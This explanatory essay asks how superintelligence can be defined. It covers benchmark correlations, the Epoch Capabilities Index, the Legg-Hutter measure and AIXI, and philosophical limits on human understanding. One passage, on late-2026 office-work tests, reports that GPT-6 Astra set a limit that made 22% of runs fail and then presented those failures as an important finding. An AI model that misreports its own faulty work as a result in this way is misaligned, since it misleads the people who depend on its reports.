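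Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss similar failures in programs that classify images. A mistake that no human would make might show that a program was far below human level if intelligence were a single dimension, but if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot. Optical illusions reveal blind spots in people too, and nobody takes these as evidence that people lack general intelligence. The same reasoning applies to KataGo. It was still far better than people at nearly every position that arises in normal play, but it did not dominate them at Go, because a person who knew the trick could win.

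### Whether any system could dominate

Kelly argues that no system can be best at everything, because every engineering design involves trade-offs. A mind that does everything, he thinks, will do each thing less well than a specialist. Goldfeder and his colleagues support a similar view with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which in their summary means that no single learning method works best for every problem. They add that training one model on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, and they doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either task.

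These considerations do not rule out a system that dominates people. The theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn, but a superintelligence only has to outperform people in the domains that interest them. It does not have to match the best specialised machine in each one. If people are as specialised as Goldfeder and his colleagues say, they face the same trade-offs, and a machine with far more memory and computing power could outperform any person even if it were worse than specialised machines.

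A designer could also combine specialists. Kelly observes that machines as a group outdo people at running speed, lifting and precise cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. If a program sent each task to the best available specialist, the combination could outdo people at any task where one of its specialists did. Goldfeder and his colleagues recommend something similar, and note that some current models already send different tasks to different parts of themselves. Tasks that need several abilities at once would still be difficult if the parts coordinated badly. Bostrom's definition left open whether a company counts as one intellect, and the same question applies to a combination of specialists.

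### What correlations between abilities prove

The choice of weights matters less if abilities rise and fall together. If minds ranked in nearly the same order in every domain, almost any set of weights would produce a similar ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the correlations are fairly strong. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single factor, $g$, to explain it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Statisticians can estimate $g$ with a sum of test scores, weighted to capture as much of the variation between people as possible, typically 40–60%. When researchers built different sets of tests independently, the resulting $g$ scores correlated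 at more than 0.95, so the choice of tests has little effect on how people rank.

The correlations do not show that $g$ is a single thing in the brain. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. But as Krakauer explains, the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many separate processes, some of which were shared with other tests. It could also appear if developing one ability helped people develop others. On either account, $g$ summarises a person's abilities without causing them.

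AI models show a similar pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for those of different types, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation between 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Two earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

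Epoch uses this pattern to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives difficulty ratings to benchmarks as well as capability ratings to models, much as chess websites rate puzzles as well as players. If $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, the expected score is

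$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $a_b$ measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula has only one number for each model, so it would fit badly if models had very different strengths. In fact it fits 39 benchmarks well, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The "Claudiness" of the title is a second, much smaller factor. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

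The index ranks models but doesn't measure how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130.

Epoch describes two possible reasons why one number works so well. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability underlies success at many tasks, and the "contingent" one is that developers work separately on each ability because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch regards Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Under that explanation, the correlations between scores could weaken if developers specialised, as Goldfeder and his colleagues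 want them to.

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample with both will show strong correlations even if models of the same age have different strengths. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. For models released from September 2024 on, when developers had begun training models to reason at length, the figure was 64%. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence of a real decline.

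Even a perfect correlation between abilities within one group does not show how to compare its members with outsiders. Suppose one person scores 40 in mathematics and 80 in practical judgement, and another scores 60 and 90. One AI system scores 80 in mathematics and 30 in judgement, and another scores 95 and 50. In each pair, the one with the higher mathematics score also has the higher judgement score, so a single scale fits each pair perfectly. But both systems score higher than both people in mathematics and lower in judgement, and across all four, higher scores in mathematics tend to go with lower scores in judgement.

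A strong correlation among people therefore makes a mathematics test useful evidence about a person's other abilities, but not about a machine's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests, on which language models can already score above the human average without having the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people. Inferring a machine's other abilities from its test score would be safer if researchers found a mechanism behind $g$ and showed that machines had it too, but so far nobody has.

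### The uneven record of late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures but still made mistakes in office work that a competent employee would avoid. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test based on tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the work. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

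*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index. Earlier models showed a similar split. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version restricted to software engineering.

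The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges consider an AI's work on paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2.5% for the best system when the index was released in October 2025, and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 later. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Progress has been fast, but judges still considered Fable 5.2's work worse than the professional's on most projects.

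ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores suggests that a capability profile can depend on the software around a model as well as on the model.

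| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | roughly tied | roughly tied |
| Epoch's staff work | 65% | 82% |
| GDPx, all domains | 19.3% | 16.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 70.3% | 79% |

Neither model is better than the other, or than people, at every task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but with gaps that are getting harder to describe. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its attempt to make the course more appealing turned it into a children's game. It fixed each problem within minutes after he complained, but it had not found any of them itself. Mollick was not always sure whether the model lacked taste or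 his instructions lacked detail.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to stay ahead at some things for as long as human minds are built differently from AI systems. The record so far is consistent with that, but many of the specific things people do better have changed within months. Tests can also make the remaining gaps look more permanent than they are. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its staff test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, so models no longer get credit for it. But rising averages do not show that the last gaps will close, because a system could average 99% across 100 domains and still score zero in one of them.

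## The mathematical definition of universal intelligence

An average over benchmarks depends on which benchmarks someone chose. Legg and Hutter tried to remove that choice by including every task a computer could generate and weighting the tasks by a rule from the theory of computation. The Legg-Hutter score is the most serious attempt so far to define intelligence without mentioning human beings. If it works, minds can be ranked by intelligence in a way that doesn't depend on what people happen to be good at.

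### Building the formula

*Universal Intelligence* models an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent must learn what to do from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. Formally, an agent $\pi$ is any rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and an environment $\mu$ is a rule that does the same for observations and rewards. The definition does not depend on how the agent works internally.

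One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which two coins are tossed and the player guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A player who always guesses one head can expect a total of 0.5, and a player who always guesses two heads can expect 0.25. This expected total is the agent's value in the environment, written $V_\mu^\pi$. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. They chose this over discounting later rewards at a fixed rate because they would have had to choose the rate, and they wanted a definition with no adjustable settings.

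The set $E$ contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests depend on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. If intelligent agents expect simple patterns, a measure of intelligence should usually give them higher scores for doing so.

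Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $U$ is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long string of random digits usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

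The Legg-Hutter score adds up the agent's values in all these environments, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi.$$

The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. It ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because chess has only a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward would score higher, since it can find some pattern in a great many environments. A program that also plans two steps ahead would generally do better. For example, it would climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down, while the cruder program would usually stay at the bottom for a small reward.

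### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

In 2000, Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score and named it AIXI. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, raising those of the hypotheses that predicted the observation and lowering the others. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores only when it expects the information to increase that reward. No agent can have a higher score, because the score is the expected total reward under the same probabilities that AIXI starts with.

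Nobody can build AIXI or calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest one that prints a certain string, someone would have to rule out all the shorter programs. Some of those may still be running after a billion years, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. A search can lower the estimate of $K$ by finding a shorter program, but often nobody can know that the estimate is final. Even if $K$ were known, considering every possible future would take far too long.

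Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition rather than a test, and compare it with the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no pattern that a program could use to compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but defining randomness as passing some fixed list of checks would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good reply to the charge that the score is ill defined, because a quantity can have an exact value that nobody can compute.

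*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that ordinary programs can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. If later rewards count for little enough, a program could store AIXI's first thousand moves in a table, do anything after that, and still score almost as high as AIXI. No program can equal AIXI, however, so for every program there is another with a higher score, and on this definition no computer program is the most intelligent possible.

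### The choice of reference machine

The formula depends on a choice of machine, which is easy to overlook. $K$ is the length of a program for a particular machine, and a task that takes a few lines in one programming language may take pages in another. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent X gets a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and agent Y does the reverse. On one machine the environments have complexities of 2 and 5 bits, so X scores $2^{-2} = 0.25$ and Y scores $2^{-5}$, or about 0.03. A second machine swaps the two complexities, so Y now scores higher than X.

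| Reference machine | Complexity of environment 1 | Complexity of environment 2 | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 5 bits | 0.25 | about 0.03 |
| Second | 5 bits | 2 bits | about 0.03 | 0.25 |

X's measured intelligence is eight times Y's with the first machine but one-eighth of Y's with the second, even though neither agent has changed.

The usual answer to worries about the reference machine is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the example is a pair of programming languages: a single constant limits how far complexity measured in Lisp can differ from complexity measured in Python, for every string. If the constant is $c$ bits, then

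$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \leq c.$$

This is reassuring for long strings. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, expected complexity estimates from different reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was practically unique. The shortest program for the novel presumably runs to millions of bits, so a difference of a few hundred hardly matters.

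The theorem helps much less with the Legg-Hutter score, because the score uses complexity as an exponent. A difference of $c$ bits in complexity multiplies or divides a weight by $2^c$. In the two-environment example, $c$ is only 3, which is enough to change each score by a factor of eight and reverse the order. A constant of 200 bits would allow a factor of about $10^{60}$, which barely restricts scores that lie between 0 and 1.

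The environments with the most weight have the shortest programs, where a constant matters most. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences, because for any given sequence some machine makes it as simple as possible. A machine can also make a simple sequence count as complex. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives the example of a universal machine on which a string of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length.

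### How far the machine can move a score

If a system only makes predictions, a bad choice of machine adds just a constant number of mistakes. A system guessing the next digit of a computable sequence sees the correct digit whatever it guessed, so it gradually corrects its starting assumptions. But an agent such as AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that an action it avoids would have been harmless.

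Leike and Hutter use this difference to make AIXI follow almost any rule. For the rule "do nothing", they construct a machine that assigns a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. As long as AIXI expects more than some tiny reward $\varepsilon$ from doing nothing, it will not risk acting. It also never gets evidence that it is not in this environment, because the environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent disobeys. On a machine constructed in a similar way, AIXI would predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

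An agent's score therefore depends heavily on the choice of machine. A version of AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. The measure can also be chosen so that an existing AIXI scores badly. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and gives the maximum reward forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum on some machine.

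These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the ideal intelligence. AIXI scores highest only if it uses the same machine as the scorer, so Leike and Hutter call AIXI, which Hutter invented, a "relative theory". Legg and Hutter had also cited a proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally wherever a general agent can. Leike and Hutter reply that the proof does not apply to the class of all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. Extra exploration would help, but an agent that explored enough to avoid the problem would sometimes have to take actions it expected to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

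Dominance is the only kind of lead that holds however the tasks are weighted. Leike and Hutter also prove that when the list of tasks includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. For every agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes a rival as soon as it behaves differently, so even an agent that does nothing is best in some environment. A superintelligence could therefore dominate people only over a narrower list of tasks, and computation theory does not specify that list.

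### Whether simple environments decide everything

Someone who accepts a particular machine might still object to the weights. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's performance on those of 100 or less almost completely determines its score. Alexander does not show how he arrived at 100, and the level must depend on the machine. But the weights add up to at most 1, so environments below some level of complexity must carry 99% of the total weight.

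The objection matters because many of the abilities people associate with superintelligence involve complicated environments. A realistic description of a company and its market would presumably take far more than 1,000 bits. An environment of 1,000 bits has a weight of about $10^{-301}$, so outperforming people in a billion of them would add less than $10^{-290}$ to a system's score, and a slight improvement at a trivial guessing game could add more.

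A simple environment can still be difficult. Legg and Hutter distinguish an environment's complexity from its difficulty. An elaborate environment that always gives the maximum reward is complex, but any agent succeeds in it. The rules of Go, by contrast, fit on a page, but playing it well is hard. An agent with a high score would therefore need to be good at some difficult things, though these might not include running a company.

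In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski object to the reason for the weights, saying they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They accept that simplicity can be a useful guide when choosing algorithms, but the usual argument for that does not assume that the truth is simple. Legg and Hutter have a partial defence, which is that some bias towards simplicity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many environments and only finitely many at each level of complexity, so if the weights have a finite total, very complex environments must together get very little weight. This does not justify halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity, and it would allow environments of 500 bits to have more weight than those of 5.

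Alexander proposes replacing the weighted sum with an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward in it. Winning by a little then counts as much as winning by a lot, and simple environments get no automatic advantage. With infinitely many voters, the method needs a mathematical object called an ultrafilter to specify which sets of environments count as a winning majority. Mathematicians have proved that suitable ultrafilters exist but that nobody can write one down. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently. Alexander welcomes this because he thinks there may be different types of intelligence, but it means his method does not produce a single scale either.

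### An approximate test and the search for a natural machine

The most practical reply to these objections is to choose a simple machine and test agents on it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, and added a ninth to produce random symbols. They generated programs at random, treated each as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. They didn't need to calculate $K$, because random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, which gives roughly the right weights. They discarded programs that ran for too long.

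Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. When the agents had 100,000 turns in each environment, their scores followed the expected order, with an agent that acted at random at the bottom and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, at the top. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it was slow to learn. Small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, made little difference to the results. Legg and Veness looked at some of the programs and found many of those about 30 symbols long incomprehensible, but the test still worked because a computer could add up the rewards.

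This evidence is encouraging but limited. All the agents were fairly simple, and they differed in ways that would probably show up on almost any machine. Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine, and acknowledge that the choice can have a significant effect. They note that a machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog, a language based on logic, to environments with logical rules.

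A principled way of picking out "natural" machines would answer the objection better. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt by Markus Müller, who looked at how easily universal machines can imitate one another. He hoped this would lead to one stable set of probabilities for the machines, but no such set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike objects that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Requiring a short translation also gives little protection, since with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the machine that deters AIXI from breaking a rule needs only about 7 bits to imitate an ordinary one.

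Still, the disastrous machines in these proofs are all contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural. Their theorems do not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change which of two very capable systems ranks as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for such systems. They may well be right, but nobody has proved it, and defining "simple machine" requires first choosing a machine on which to measure simplicity.

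### The return of the human standard

The score was meant to be defined without reference to people, but "superintelligent" means more intelligent than people, so we still need to know how people score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would do much better than some existing learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. Legg and Veness report that in a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, using small artificial environments, people did no better than a simple algorithm that keeps a table of rewards. They suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited algorithms better than people. If a full test gave similar results, a slightly better version of that algorithm would count as superhuman, but hardly anyone would call it a superintelligence.

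*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score more modestly. The report defines superintelligence by comparison with large groups of human experts and calls its use of the score "not literal". Genewein and colleagues use the score to ground the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AIXI at the far end, which lets them discuss progress from AGI to superintelligence without stating an exact threshold for either. This doesn't require anyone to compute the score, which is impossible, but it does depend on the choice of machine, because a different machine can give a different continuum and put a different agent at the end of it. Genewein and colleagues concede that this choice may cause problems in practice as well as in theory.

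They also suggest restricting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest" if "all computable tasks" seems too broad. A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. A softer version would keep every task but make the interesting ones more probable, by choosing a reference machine on which they have short descriptions. That would deal with the table-keeping program and with environments that reward agents for doing nothing. But someone would have to decide what interests people, and how much more a medical diagnosis should count than a game of Go. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" left the same questions open, and the formula can't be used to settle them, because the answers would have to be built into it before anyone could calculate a score.

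## What human minds can and cannot understand

None of the definitions so far requires people to understand how a system gets its results. If a system had what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, a mind better in kind than ours, they might never be able to. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether some truths are permanently beyond human thought. Since the autumn of 2026, AI systems have also provided evidence on this question by proving important theorems faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

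### The case for permanent limits

Bats find insects by shrieking and listening for the echoes. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a zoologist could learn every physical fact about this sense and still not know what it is like to have it. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel thought there were probably facts that humans could never comprehend, however long the species lasted.

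This limit has little to do with intelligence. A superintelligence with no sonar, and perhaps no experiences at all, would know no better than the zoologist what it is like to be a bat. Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986) has a more relevant example. Some adults have a permanent mental age of about nine and cannot learn general relativity. If everyone were like them, the theory would still be true, but nobody could conceive of it. Nagel thought other adults might be in the same position relative to some higher mind.

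The philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. McGinn argued that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. In his view, introspection acquaints people with consciousness but not with the brain. The senses show them the brain, but only as an object in space, and nothing they could see there would seem to explain experience. He also ruled out inferring the property from what people observe, because he thought that scientists form theoretical concepts by analogy with observed things. This last step is the weakest, since physicists arrived at the concept of curved spacetime even though it is far from anything people observe.

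The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argued that abilities and limits have the same source. Children learn a language quickly from few examples because they are born expecting certain kinds of language, and those expectations would make a very different kind hard to learn. If people's ability to do science also depends on inborn expectations, some true theories may be too far from those expectations for people to understand.

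The argument makes it plausible that limits exist, but does not show where they are. Vlerick (2017) complains in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* that philosophers rarely explain how genes are supposed to constrain scientific theories. He argues that this vagueness often leads them to conclude without good reason that people are cognitively closed to parts of the world. An inborn expectation might slow learning without preventing it. For example, most people expect a moving object to stop unless something keeps pushing it, but students of physics learn otherwise.

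### Whether the senses hide reality

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that what people perceive almost certainly does not resemble what is really there. In his interface theory, he compares perception to a computer screen, where a file may appear as a blue rectangle although nothing in the computer's memory is blue or rectangular. He thinks everything people perceive is like that icon, including physical objects and even space and time. According to the theory, evolution gave people perceptions that help them survive and reproduce.

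His argument comes from evolutionary game theory. Suppose an animal has to choose between two foods, each containing an amount of salt between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The healthiest amount is 50. The animal's payoff is 50 for that amount and falls by one for each unit away from it. The animal can see only two colours. If one colour marks amounts below 50 and the other amounts above, foods of either colour have an average payoff of 25, so the colours don't help the animal choose. If one colour instead marks amounts from 25 to 75 and the other marks both extremes, the animal can prefer the first colour and get 31.25 on average. Natural selection favours an animal that sees the second way, even though it can't tell too little salt from too much. Hoffman and his colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind, which covers most possible ways of assigning payoffs when there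 are many possible perceptions.

Critics reply that real animals use the same perceptions for many purposes. Suppose the animals sometimes need as much salt as they can get. The first can then pick the colour for high amounts and get 62.5 units on average, while the second can do no better than chance and gets 50. In 2022 the psychologists Marlene Berke, Brian Scholl and their colleagues simulated organisms whose goals changed while their perceptual systems stayed fixed, and found that this favoured accurate perception. Hoffman's theorem counts all possible payoff functions equally, including many that no animal ever faces together.

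Another common objection is that Hoffman's theory undermines itself. It implies that perception is not a guide to reality, but the evidence for evolution, such as fossils, comes from perception. Hoffman answers that he relies only on the mathematics of natural selection, and that evolution need not have made logic unreliable too. But the mathematics applies to human beings only if something like natural selection really produced them.

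Even if Hoffman is right about the senses, his theory doesn't show that people cannot conceive of what they cannot perceive. He has proposed his own account of the reality behind our perceptions, which he could not do if it were inconceivable. It is also unclear whether a machine would perceive reality more accurately, because if selection for survival produces useful illusions, training for reward might do the same.

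### Tools that extend the mind

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue that believers in permanent mysteries confuse several kinds of limit. A related paper, *The end of inquiry?*, distinguishes being able to represent something from understanding it intuitively. Nobody can picture a cube in four dimensions, but it is easy to represent one. Each corner is a list of four digits, each 0 or 1, such as 0110, so there are 16 corners. Edges join corners that differ in one digit, so each corner has four edges and the cube has 32. A schoolchild can check these facts without visualising the cube. McGinn's cognitive closure would have to be a failure of representation, which is much harder to establish than a failure of intuition.

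People also think with tools. Boudry's example, in The Conversation's *Human intelligence*, is instruments that detect what the senses cannot. Writing and algebra extend thought in a similar way. Almost anyone can learn to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, though few people can do it in their heads. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, suggested that computers allow "externalized deductions" that need not fit into human short-term memory. Institutions help too. A large physics experiment depends on the knowledge of thousands of specialists, none of whom could run it alone.

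Boudry and colleagues stress that people can combine these tools and keep inventing new ones. Just 20 tools allow more than a million combinations. They therefore challenge their opponents to show, for each supposed mystery, that no combination would bring people any closer to a solution.

Nobody could meet that challenge, because it would require surveying tools that do not yet exist. But an endless supply of tools does not guarantee that humans can know every truth, just as the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, ... goes on forever but contains no odd numbers. The argument is a good reply to anyone who infers permanent ignorance from the limits of an unaided brain, but it leaves open whether there are truths humans can never know.

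Tools also make it less clear who understands the result. If a thousand physicists each understand one part of an experiment, the group can justify its conclusion even though no member can explain all of it. Shared understanding of this kind may be enough to say that humanity can understand a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that any single person can.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic still. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he described people as "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* reports that when an interviewer asked him about consciousness, he replied that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". It also reports that the astrophysicist Martin Rees has challenged his optimism. The words "worth understanding" make Deutsch's claim harder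 to refute, since he could say that whatever stayed mysterious was not worth understanding.

Deutsch starts from the principle that a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. He holds that explaining things is also a kind of computation, and that people already have a universal ability to do it. On this view, a superintelligence could not understand any explanation that people were inherently unable to understand. It could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people could add both to their own minds with better technology.

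People are certainly universal computers in one sense, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by hand. But a person can carry out a program without understanding what it does. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Deutsch can reply that understanding comes from running the right program in one's head, not from following instructions on paper. However, he could then no longer use the pencil-and-paper argument to prove universality, because it does not show that a brain can adopt any program as its own way of thinking.

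Nagel's example is an adult with a mental age of nine, who can speak, read and follow simple written instructions. By the pencil-and-paper standard, that adult is a universal computer too. Yet such a person seems unable to understand general relativity, however much paper they have. Deutsch would have to explain this failure by something other than a lack of universality, and that factor might also separate ordinary adults from a superintelligence.

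Time is the other difficulty. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one fragment of a word. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to do them.

Logic provides a more exact example of the same problem. For a given set of axioms for mathematics, no computable formula puts an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of the theorem. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit, and logicians have shown that no program can decide this. Some short theorems must therefore have shortest proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime. Adding axioms can shorten many of these proofs, but the same argument then applies to the larger set of axioms.

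A superintelligence would face theorems like this too, but their proofs would have to be longer. If it could follow proofs a million times longer than any person can read, there would very probably be theorems whose proofs it could follow and people could only take on trust, though a student might be able to check any single step. So even if Deutsch is right that people can understand anything in principle, a superintelligence could understand things that no actual human being ever will.

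### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess offers a small test of whether human experts can learn concepts from a superhuman system. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for concepts, represented as directions in the network's internal activity. They kept only concepts that another AI system lacked but could learn from examples, and that contained something missing from human games.

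They then recruited four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. Each player first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

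| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, so AlphaZero could sacrifice its queen several moves later. The grandmaster who attempted this puzzle chose a more natural bishop move. He missed the idea in the first four puzzles for this concept but found the right plan in two of the four later ones. With another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a similar position afterwards.

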